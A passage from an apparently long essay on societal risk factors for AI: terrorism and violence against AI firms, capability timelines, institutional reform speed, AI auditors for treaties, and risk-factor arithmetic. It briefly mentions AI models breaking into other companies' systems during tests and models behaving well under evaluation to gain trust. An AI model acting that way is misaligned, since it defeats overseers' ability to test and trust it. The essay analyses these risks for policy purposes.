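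Suppose that after a deadly attack, a president takes control of the strongest models on grounds of national security and classifies their test results. Outside evaluators lose access. An official deciding whether to deploy a new model then hears only from people who want it deployed, and nobody notices a fault that an outsider would have found. This is the kind of specific story Yudkowsky asked for. The attack could have this effect even if the terrorists knew nothing about AI research.

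A terrorist attack could also lead to a good law, but secrecy and military control look more likely under the present American government, because the president opposes slowing AI development and Congress has done little to check him. Even a strict law might address the wrong danger, because rules written after an attack would probably cover what users ask AI to do and might do nothing about an AI system that causes harm on its own.

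Legislators could improve the odds by drafting an emergency law in calm times, with an early expiry date and a requirement that judges review each use of its powers. The Patriot Act shows that expiry dates aren't enough, since Congress can keep renewing a power whose main use is secret. Regular public reports on how officials use the powers would make renewal less automatic.

### Violence against AI developers

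On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Four days later a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The bomb set a gate on fire and hurt nobody, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police found him carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction". Gunfire also hit Altman's home within days, as Barr (2026) reported in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*.

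Prosecutors charged the Texan with attempted murder, and a federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism. He pleaded not guilty in May (Newsday, 2026). New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026), so his beliefs about AI may only partly explain the attack.

Other incidents involved data centres or AI laboratories:

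- **Nepal, 2025:** Demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access nationwide, according to The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group. It was not an AI data centre.
- **Arizona, June 2026:** An explosion damaged a substation that supplies a data centre. Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, reports five felony charges against a 23-year-old. The location alone doesn't show that AI was the target.
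- **September 2026:** Protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*.
- **American towns, 2026:** Local officials have received threats over data centres, and police have arrested residents at public meetings, as Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

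This list is probably incomplete, because most attacks on AI targets attract little attention, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology.

*Beyond Misuse* suggests that when an automated system replaces a worker or denies someone a benefit, anger may turn towards visible targets, such as a chief executive or a building, because no identifiable person made the decision. This explanation for how attackers choose targets draws on historical comparisons and a few early cases, and is still untested.

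### Security and peaceful critics

AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* reports that AI companies are hiring counter-terrorism experts. But a researcher cited by the Soufan Center (2026) suggests that attackers who can't reach executives will turn to local officials, who have no guards.

Violence also gives companies a reason to publish less about where their data centres are and who works in them. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but inspectors would need the same information to verify a limit on training. *Beyond Misuse* adds that a disillusioned AI researcher could become a threat from inside a company. If security staff responded by treating every worried safety researcher as a suspect, the company would hear fewer warnings.

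Peaceful campaigners condemned the attack on Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, said the accused had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous.

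The attacks don't seem to have discredited concern about AI, which was as common among Americans in June as it had been in 2023. Critics face more surveillance, but the April attacks can't have caused the Philadelphia bulletin, which came out four months earlier. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that one of the leading AI companies was joining in the surveillance. A company whose staff receive threats has good reason to investigate those threats, but tracking activists in general would also cover people who only want stricter laws.

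This could make violence more likely. *Beyond Misuse* argues that grievances like these have tended to turn violent when people felt real harm and saw no legitimate way to stop it. Two researchers quoted by The National (2026) warn against equating organised opposition to data centres, or calls for regulation, with extremism. A government that answers peaceful critics with police surveillance closes off one of the alternatives to violence.

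### Could violence slow AI down?

Terrorists rarely get what they want. In a 2006 study of 28 groups, the political scientist Max Abrahms found that they had achieved only 7 per cent of their 42 policy aims. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. But Robert Pape found in 2003 that about half of the completed suicide-bombing campaigns he studied had won some concession. Those campaigns mostly tried to make a government withdraw its forces from a territory, whereas no single government or company could stop AI development, because its rivals would carry on.

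Physical damage would also achieve little. At the growth rate in Gan's example, new computing power would replace a 5 per cent loss in about two weeks. The political reaction would last much longer. English textile workers known as the Luddites began breaking machines in 1811. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death the following year, and the machines remained in use.

### Terrorism compared with war

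Of the three paths, the political response to terrorism has the best evidence. The September 11 attacks were cheap to carry out, and they changed the laws and wars of a powerful country for decades. Expecting AI policy to change as much is an inference from that one case. Terrorists who misuse AI could do more direct harm, especially by causing a pandemic, but the known cases are small and AI may have added little to them. Violence against AI developers has frightened people, but so far it has not visibly changed how companies build AI.

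Terrorism has a much less direct effect on AI than war, because terrorists can't order a company to hand over its models or move a national budget into weapons, as a government at war can. But war mostly pushes governments to use AI sooner and with fewer checks, while the effect of a terrorist attack depends much more on who is in office, which laws are ready and whom the public blames. The same attack could lead to compulsory testing of AI in one year and secret military control of it in another.

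## Can institutions improve before advanced AI arrives?

After a terrorist attack, a government mostly relies on the laws, experts and proposals it already has. It would probably do the same in an emergency caused by AI, so better institutions can help only if people build them beforehand. How long people have depends on how fast AI is improving.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

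METR (2026) reports that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

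If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three. By late 2029, AI would complete tasks that take an expert almost 14 working years. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, AI would by then complete only tasks that take an expert about six months.

Some of METR's time horizon measurements are rough, because in January it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size matters little for planning, because time horizons now grow by that much in just over four months.

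Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, so models could move through that range quickly without improving much. This may make earlier progress look greater than it was, but it can't explain the growth in time horizons since March 2025, which was all above half an hour.

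A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

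*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimated that on 1 September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, which was about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the benchmark figure was still 33 times the figure for real work at OpenAI. If AI improved as fast at real work as it does at METR's tasks, its performance at real work would be about 18 months behind, but Naam finds that it is improving more slowly. The comparison may underrate AI, since some of the tasks people try at work may be impossible for anyone.

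### Three years or thirty?

The shortest forecasts come from people who expect AI to automate AI research soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows down. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

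Their main new evidence is a METR report estimating that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. That is weak evidence for such a large change, though several simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues also give dates in 2027 or 2028.

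OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that Legg gave minimal AGI an even chance by 2028 and expected AI with the full range of human abilities three to six years later. Minimal AGI means an AI agent that can do the mental work most people typically do. In November 2026 Legg raised his estimate for minimal AGI by 2028 to a provisional 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The median expert in the LEAP survey does not expect something close to advanced AI until around 2050.

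The best-known case for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and people changing how they work to use them. The last step can be slow. After Edison's first power station opened, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, jobs and training around it. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so AI can't simply read it.

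In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that a sudden break, such as AI improving itself, could overturn this view.

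The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is persuasive for the economy, but less so for catastrophes. An AI company can use a new model for AI research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. The models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did so during tests. Legislators should therefore treat three years as a serious possibility, but it would be reckless to plan as if it could not take longer.

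### How long do reforms take?

| Reform | First step | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | The government announced a taskforce in April 2023 | November 2023 | Just over 6 months |
| California's SB-53 | A senator introduced the bill in January 2025 | January 2026 | About 1 year |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | The Commission proposed the law in April 2021 | August 2026 | Just over 5 years |
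| EU AI Act, most duties for "high-risk" uses | The same proposal | Due in December 2027 | Over 6 years |
| Proportional voting in New Zealand | The government set up a royal commission in 1985 | First election in 1996 | 11 years |
| Competitive exams for the British civil service | An official report recommended them in 1854 | General rule from 1870 | 16 years |

These times are probably too optimistic a guide to future reforms, because the table leaves out reforms that failed. SB-53 also followed a broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The law took almost two years if we count from that bill.

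Britain set up the institute quickly because the prime minister wanted it and it needed no new law. But the institute had no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Bodies set up quickly often lack such powers, because a minister can create an advisory body in months, but a body that can fine a company usually needs a statute.

The European law was slow partly because it changed along the way. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models after the Commission had made its proposal. A faster law might have missed these models, which now matter most. But some of the delay was less useful. In *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, Mills (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026)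 dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU only gained time.

### What could be ready in time?

A regulator can hire experts, adopt a forecasting tool or open a confidential channel for reporting incidents within weeks or months. Statutes, new agencies and treaties usually take years. Education, political culture and the social sciences change over decades, and even clear research results can go unused for a long time. For example, American intelligence agencies paid for forecasting tournaments that ended in 2015, and analysts still hardly use the lessons from them.

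An invented example shows how the best choice depends on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose a reporting channel takes three months to open and then does 1 unit of good a year. A testing law takes two and a half years and then does 4 units a year. Better civic education takes 20 years to affect who runs the country, but then does 20 units a year. The table shows the total good each does before advanced AI arrives.

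| Improvement | AI in 3 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | 2.75 | 9.75 | 29.75 |
| Testing law | 2 | 30 | 110 |
| Civic education | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The channel does the most good if AI is three years away, the law if it is ten years away, and education if it is thirty. Nobody knows the date, but with a 50 per cent chance of three years, 30 per cent of ten and 20 per cent of thirty, the expected totals are about 10 units for the channel, 32 for the law and 40 for education. Education has the highest expected total even though it has an 80 per cent chance of arriving too late.

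That result depends heavily on education doing 20 units of good a year, and there is no evidence for a figure that large. At 10 units a year, education's expected total falls to 20 and the law ranks first. The example does show that a high chance of AI within three years doesn't by itself rule out slow reforms, but their supporters have to show that the eventual benefit is very large.

The example also treats the reforms as separate, but fast reforms often depend on slow ones. Britain's fast hiring in 2023 drew on years of donor-funded research, and the Patriot Act drew on powers that officials already wanted. So drafting a testing law that has no chance of passing this year may still shorten the delay in passing one after an accident.

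### Could AI speed up institutions?

AI might help people to build better institutions sooner. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt develop this idea in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which describes three groups of tools:

- **Tools for knowing** would help people see problems coming and judge what to do. They include AI forecasters, fact-checkers and assistants for philosophical questions.
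- **Tools for coordinating** would help people reach agreements and keep them, for example by negotiating on their behalf or checking that everyone complies with a treaty.
- **Tools for specific risks** would automate safety research, protect AI models from theft or detect a new virus early.

Companies will build many of these tools eventually, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that getting one even a few months earlier could matter a great deal. For example, suppose AI that can find flaws in power-grid software becomes widely available in June, but a tool that repairs them isn't ready until September. Attackers would have three months to exploit the flaws. If a donor's funding made the repair tool ready four months sooner, defenders would have it before June. But if the tool were two years behind, four months would close only a sixth of the gap. Speeding up a defence by a few months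 is therefore most valuable when it and the danger would arrive close together.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to get an AI tool developed and used sooner. Researchers can collect examples of good work for training models, or write tests that show developers what to improve. Companies can reserve computing power for safety research. Governments can prepare their staff and purchasing rules so that they can use a tool as soon as it works. Most of these steps don't require agreement from rivals, as slowing down a dangerous technology would. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

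METR's results on judgement are a problem for this plan. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, but they can't easily check whether a policy is wise that way. AI may therefore get better at speeding up AI research before it gets better at helping ministers decide how to respond. This makes better training data and tests for judgement especially valuable, though it suggests they will be hard to produce.

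Faster tools could also speed up AI development. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that a negotiation tool is far from the core of AI research. Such a tool might attract some investment to AI, but it would draw talented people away from making models more powerful. The concern is stronger for tools that automate safety research, because a system that can run safety experiments can probably run capability experiments too.

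### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

A year later, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduced a series that describes possible tools in more detail. One part, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, outlines an AI auditor that could check whether an organisation is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets to the other side.

Suppose two AI companies agree to limit the computing power they use for any one training run. Each fears that the other will cheat, but neither wants to show a competitor its records. The auditor would work in five steps:

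1. The companies jointly hire the auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether any run since January has exceeded the limit.
2. The first company gives the auditor access to all its data, including chip records, electricity bills and staff messages.
3. The auditor looks for gaps and contradictions. If the chip records stop for three weeks but the electricity bills don't fall, it asks for the missing records.
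4. It writes a report that answers the agreed questions and says how sure it is that the company gave it full access and didn't try to mislead it.
5. Both companies receive the report, and the auditor deletes the data. It then examines the second company in the same way.

Human inspectors could do much of this, but they remember what they see, and one might later work for a competitor. An AI auditor could read everything and then have its memory erased. The rivals also would not learn from its report how close their race is.

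The auditor would have to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly accused an honest company in 5 per cent of monthly audits, the company would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false accusation within a year, and few agreements would survive that. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 1.2 per cent.

A cheating company could also build a false set of records, or train a model in an undisclosed data centre. Forethought suggests starting with prototypes for telling a real environment from a counterfeit one. Finding a secret data centre would still require satellites, chip sales records or visits. America and China would also have to agree on who builds the auditor, because neither would trust a model that the other had trained. Proving exactly which program is running on a computer might help, but that program could still contain a bias that neither side can find.

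Another difficulty for AI negotiators is that each side can gain by lying. Suppose a company would accept a delay of up to 80 days before using a new model, and a regulator would accept as little as 50. A mediator that knew both figures could propose 65 days. But if the company claims that its maximum is 60 and the regulator claims that its minimum is 70, the mediator will find no deal, although many were possible. Forethought accepts that no design can completely remove this problem, but hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile.

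### What people have built so far

The tools that already work are much simpler. The Habermas Machine has helped small groups find statements they can agree on, and a service called Chord offers AI facilitation. AI forecasters are now about as accurate as good human ones on ordinary questions. Forethought thinks that current models are nearly good enough for quick group decisions, but that nobody can yet provide the security high-stakes negotiation would need.

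Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models may be the closest thing to an AI auditor. Claude reviewed millions of transcripts, far more than people could have read. But Anthropic chose the questions and made the model that answered them, so the search is only weak evidence that rivals could trust such a system. There seems to be no public example of competing AI companies or hostile states using an AI auditor to check an agreement.

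Government watchdogs could start sooner, because many already have a legal right to the records they need. Forethought proposes that AI compare an institution's public statements with its internal documents and pass serious contradictions to human investigators. Developers could first test this on old cases where investigators already know what happened, such as that of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails were released. A regulator of AI companies could use the same method to compare a company's safety reports with its test results.

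### Cooperation and collusion

A tool that helps people cooperate also helps them conspire. Companies could use a confidential negotiator to fix prices, and plotters could use one to plan a coup. Even a good agreement can look like collusion, since two AI companies that agree to delay their models are also limiting competition.

Forethought replies that people will build coordination tools anyway, and that the public could use them to resist small groups that conspire. This reply has some merit, because five executives can already meet for dinner, while a million citizens have no easy way to find out what they agree on. Tools that make discussion easier should therefore help large groups more than small ones.

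But the argument is much weaker for confidential verification. People planning a coup mainly lack trust in each other, because any of them might inform the police. An AI auditor that could prove nobody had talked would remove one of the main obstacles. The safest tools are probably those that work in the open, such as public facilitation. For secret audits, a law could require the parties to register each agreement with a court or regulator, which would keep their data confidential but not the agreement itself.

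### Will institutions use the tools?

Slow adoption is a more immediate problem. If AI changes the economy slowly because companies need decades to reorganise around it, it may improve government slowly too, because ministries may need just as long. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses, and warns that expensive tools may mainly help the rich.

AI also can't remove the parts of a reform that depend on consent. The EU needed roughly five years to get its powers over general-purpose models. If half of that time went on research and drafting, and AI had done that work instantly, the law would still have taken more than two and a half years, because governments and parties had to bargain and companies needed time to prepare.

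Small pilots are the best available way to improve institutions before advanced AI arrives. An audit office can try a tool on its own records this year without a new law, and its staff will learn what the tool gets wrong. If a crisis later makes ministers willing to act, they will have a working tool and people who know how to use it.

### Trusting a system that is wrong

Forethought cites the British Post Office scandal as a reason for better oversight. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its Horizon accounting software wrongly showed that money was missing. AI that compared the Post Office's public claims with its internal records might have exposed this much earlier. But the scandal is also a warning about relying on such tools, because courts convicted innocent people partly by trusting Horizon.

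AI could repeat this mistake on a larger scale. A model's answers may match what officials want to hear, and if many regulators use the same model, they will share its errors. Some checks are inexpensive. For example, an arbitration service could run an AI judge alongside human judges for a year and compare their decisions before letting the AI decide cases. Staff could then re-examine a random sample of the AI's decisions, including those that nobody complained about.

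These checks work well for ordinary mistakes, but not for a model that behaves well in tests in order to gain trust. If AI systems might deceive people, an institution shouldn't rely on one of them to check whether the others are safe. It can at least use models from several companies and make sure its staff can still do the work without them.

### Will the market build them anyway?

Businesses will pay for faster negotiation and cheaper arbitration, so a donor who funds these may only replace private money. The Forethought appendices acknowledge that companies may soon cancel out any head start, and that new models may make a tool obsolete. Software built around a 2026 model's weaknesses could be useless a year later, but a good collection of real negotiations, with notes on what went wrong, could help train many later models.

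The market is much less likely to supply tools whose benefits spread across the whole world. No company would earn back the cost of creating an auditor that America and China both trust, even if the auditor prevented a catastrophe. Governments and donors who want AI to speed up institutions should therefore start with these tools, especially since such an auditor would take years to earn both countries' trust.

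## Which of these forces matters most?

Tension between great powers is probably a bigger threat to AI going well than terrorism, social unrest or poor forecasting. But an extra person or dollar would probably do more good improving the rules for AI companies than easing that tension, because relations between America and China are so hard to influence.

### How to measure a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defined the contribution of a risk factor as

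P(catastrophe at its present level) − P(catastrophe at its lowest achievable level)

Suppose the chance that AI goes badly is 12 per cent now, and would be 9 per cent if diplomats reduced tension as far as they could. Tension then contributes 3 percentage points. For a security factor, such as competent government, we compare the current level with the highest achievable one. If the best government that reformers could realistically create would cut the chance from 12 to 8 per cent, the shortfall in competent government contributes 4 points.

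The formula puts social conditions on the same scale as direct dangers such as asteroids. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to existential risk this century, less than his figure for great-power war. He thought climate change mattered mainly because it strains governments and international relations, leaving them less able to solve other problems. A banking crisis or mass unemployment could likewise leave them less able to deal with AI.

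Ord was more doubtful about scenarios in which two rare disasters coincide. If two independent events each have a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is one in 10,000. A common condition that slightly worsens a large danger can therefore matter more than a rare one that worsens it a lot. This is one reason to worry more about tension than about war.

The contributions of different factors can't be added up, because factors interact. Suppose a disaster happens only if an AI company is in a hurry and its regulator is also weak. Fixing either problem would remove all of the risk, so each contributes 100 per cent and the total is 200 per cent. Now suppose that either problem alone is enough to cause the disaster. Fixing just one then changes nothing, so each contributes zero, although fixing both would remove all of the risk. Most real cases are somewhere in between, and the value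 of improving one factor depends on the state of the others.

### A war and a reform compared

This comparison uses invented numbers for the few years before advanced AI arrives. Suppose the chance that AI goes badly is 10 per cent if the great powers stay at peace and 20 per cent if they fight, and the chance that they fight is 3 per cent. The possibility of war then adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that AI goes badly (3 per cent of the 10-point difference). Halving the chance of war would reduce the chance that AI goes badly by 0.15 percentage points.

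Now suppose that one decision is pivotal, such as whether to deploy a poorly understood system. The decision-makers have a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly, and the wrong choice adds 10 percentage points to the chance that AI goes badly. A reform that raises their chance of choosing correctly to 52 per cent lowers the chance that AI goes badly by 0.2 points (2 per cent of 10). This makes the reform the slightly better option, but small changes to the assumptions can reverse the ranking.

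| Change to the assumptions | Gain from less war (points) | Gain from the reform (points) | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.20 | Reform |
| The chance of war is 1.6% | 0.08 | 0.20 | Reform |
| The chance of war is 6% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Less war |
| War raises the risk to 30% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Less war |
| Peace efforts cut the chance of war by a tenth, not half | 0.03 | 0.20 | Reform |
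| The reform raises the chance of the right choice to only 51% | 0.15 | 0.10 | Less war |
| The wrong choice adds only 5 points | 0.15 | 0.10 | Less war |
| The pivotal decision has only an even chance of arising | 0.15 | 0.10 | Less war |

The two gains are equal if the chance of war is 4 per cent, which is within the range of published estimates. Clare's estimate for the period to 2100 implies about 1.6 per cent over three years. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates about one in three over roughly 30 years, which implies 4 per cent over three.

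The least certain assumption is how much anyone can change. Nobody has a plan that would halve the chance of a great-power war. If a peace programme cut that chance by a hundredth, from 3 to 2.97 per cent, the gain would be 0.003 points, and a reform could match it by raising the chance of the right choice from 50 to 50.03 per cent. Estimates of tractability can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, while estimates of the chance of war differ by much less.

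Unlike the war in the example, tension already exists. If it raises the chance that AI goes badly by just 1 percentage point, it adds more than three times as much risk as the war does, and halving its effect would lower that chance by 0.5 points. Nobody has measured this effect, but the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic make 1 point believable.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as "achievable" in Ord's formula. If perfect decisions were achievable, the shortfall in decision-making would contribute 5 points in this example, about 17 times as much as war. If 52 per cent were the best anyone could achieve, it would contribute only 0.2 points.

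Ord suggested that when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their size. *A critique of The Precipice*, a 2022 forum post, objects that he hardly tried to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce, and that the proportional rule comes from an unproven conjecture. The objection is fair, because in the example where perfect decisions are achievable, the rule would give 94 per cent of the money to decision-making and 6 per cent to preventing war, even if nobody knew how to improve the decision.

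The same critique proposes spending more on resilience to all kinds of disasters, but stockpiles of food and medicine would do little against an AI system that took control and kept it.

### What if AI is much less dangerous?

The starting risk of 10 per cent is disputed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, experts worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The 22 participants worked together on the question, so they knew each other's arguments.

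This disagreement matters a great deal for whether to work on AI at all, but much less for how to compare a war with a bad decision about AI. In the example, a war doubles the risk, and a wrong choice adds as much as a war does. If both effects scale with the starting risk, then for someone who puts that risk at 20 per cent, halving the chance of war lowers it by 0.3 percentage points and the reform lowers it by 0.4. For someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent, the reductions are 0.0018 and 0.0024 points. The reform is a third better in both cases.

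### Asking experts about social conditions

Researchers could measure these effects more directly by asking forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe is if a great-power war happens and how likely it is if one doesn't. No published survey seems to do this systematically for war, good government, trust and the other conditions.

The nearest method is in *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and three superforecasters to find 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' estimates of AI risk. They then estimated how much a forecaster would learn from each answer about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

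The same approach could provide the numbers for Ord's formula. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent overall and at 8 per cent if there is a great-power war, which has a 4 per cent chance. The estimate without a war must then be 4.875 per cent, because

0.04 × 8 + 0.96 × 4.875 = 5

If war could be ruled out, and if war really causes the difference, its contribution is 5 − 4.875, or 0.125 percentage points.

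But war may not cause all of the difference, because a reckless AI race could lead to both a war and an AI catastrophe. Other conditional forecasts have the same problem. Interviewers could reduce it by asking what would happen if a diplomatic accident unrelated to AI started a war.

### Which institutions matter most?

Around the start of 2022, the Effective Institutions Project published one of the few attempts to rank particular institutions. Its researchers collected 1,207 candidates from lists of large employers, foundations, universities and government bodies. They also looked at who had served on 55 global commissions and asked 92 experts to nominate powerful institutions, and 30 replied. They drew up a shortlist of 77 and wrote profiles of 41.

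They then used a model with more than 1,700 variables to estimate what a large, well-designed charitable investment could achieve at each institution. The model accounted for how hard the institution would be to influence and the chance that it would improve without the investment.

The researchers started from an 8 per cent chance of an unrecoverable disaster in the next century and estimated that better institutions could reduce it by up to 1.2 percentage points. Ten of the 41 institutions accounted for over 70 per cent of this reduction, compared with 24 per cent if the opportunities had been evenly spread. The ten were Amazon, Alphabet, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President, the US National Security Council, the US Congress, the European Union and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party.

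The numbers are very rough. The whole project took 250 to 300 hours, and for 24 of the profiles the author had no special knowledge of the institution. The group asks readers not to take its estimates literally. It also exists to improve institutions, so it has a reason to hope the benefits are large.

The list also went out of date quickly. Anthropic, which was new at the time, isn't in the top ten, although its decisions in 2026 affected AI safety far more than most governments' did. The names are therefore an unreliable guide for someone choosing where to work today. But AI companies and the American government still make most of the decisions that matter, so the finding that opportunities are concentrated has held up well. That finding is a reason not to try to improve institutions everywhere in the hope that some of the benefit reaches AI.

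The Politburo ranks near the top in importance, but few people can influence it. The researchers thought Chinese citizens and organisations might be able to, through the think tanks and academics that advise it, but that outsiders had much less chance. Its high ranking is therefore of little use to a foreign donor.

### How 80,000 Hours rates the problems

80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good, rates problems by how large they are, how few people work on them and how easy they are to solve. It now ranks AI systems that seek power first, people using AI to seize power second and engineered pandemics third. Great-power conflict ranks lower, though the organisation still recommends working on it.

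Its war profile puts the chance that war will seriously damage the long-term future this century at 0.05 to 2 per cent, without counting the ways that rivalry makes other dangers worse. It describes the problem as very hard to make progress on. Researchers don't agree on when threats deter an enemy or whether trade makes countries more peaceful, so an adviser who reaches a powerful position may still not know what to recommend.

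The profile estimates that about 13,000 people work on the most relevant parts of great-power conflict, assuming that 5 per cent of 250,000 American government staff and 5 per cent of 10,000 researchers do so. Counting other countries could double or triple the total. It compares this with about 400 people working on existential risks from AI, but that figure is out of date. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives about 1,000 people for AI alignment and control alone, and the current list gives fewer than 10,000 for reducing AI risks in general. AI risk is still probably more neglected than war, but the gap may be much smaller than the old ratio of about 33 to one.

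80,000 Hours no longer includes institutional decision-making in its ranking of the world's most pressing problems because it is a way of solving other problems, which made it hard to rank against them (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). The organisation still considers it very important. In *Improving decision making in key institutions*, 80,000 Hours estimates that between 100 and 1,000 people work full-time on the most promising reforms, and that progress is moderately tractable. It is less confident in recommending this work than work on AI safety, partly because the people it consulted disagreed so much about what to do.

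AI tools that improve society's decisions are a newer entry on the list. Zershaaneh writes in *AI for societal decision making* that 80,000 Hours would like a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people to work on these tools, but rates the work only as "sometimes recommended".

These ratings are informed guesses, and 80,000 Hours is fairly sure that its exact order is wrong. Open Philanthropy, AI safety's main donor, funded 80,000 Hours, so the ratings are not an independent check on that donor's judgement. But removing institutional decision-making from the list was sensible. Better decisions at an AI company are a way of reducing AI risk, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two matters more.

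### The case for broad work

People who favour broad work often appeal to history. The EA Forum entry on the subject quotes two thought experiments besides Beckstead's telephone example. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, biology or computing. The altruist would almost certainly have misjudged which specific issue would matter centuries later, but might have guessed correctly that peace, reflection and better institutions would help. Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who tries to save humanity by studying the Devil, and who could have done more good by contributing to science or economic growth.

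These examples show that targeted work can fail badly when people misunderstand the danger. They are weaker evidence that broad work succeeds, because Tomasik and Branwen know in hindsight which broad causes turned out well. An altruist in 1800 might have tried to spread wisdom through a school or movement that achieved nothing and was forgotten. A fair test would count the failures of both kinds of work. Ord's reply to the telephone example also applies here, since nobody in 1500 could examine the Devil.

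A better argument for broad work is that it would still be useful if AI progress stalled or AI proved less dangerous than it looks. A government that handles evidence well would still cope better with pandemics and wars. The Effective Institutions Project found some support for this. Seven of its top ten institutions for reducing existential risk were also in its top ten for improving lives over the next decade.

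Whether this robustness is worth its price depends on how likely AI is to be dangerous. Suppose a targeted project does 8 units of good if AI is dangerous and none otherwise. A broad reform does 3 units through other problems in any case, plus 1 more if AI is dangerous. If q is the probability that AI is dangerous, the targeted project is better when

8q > 3 + q

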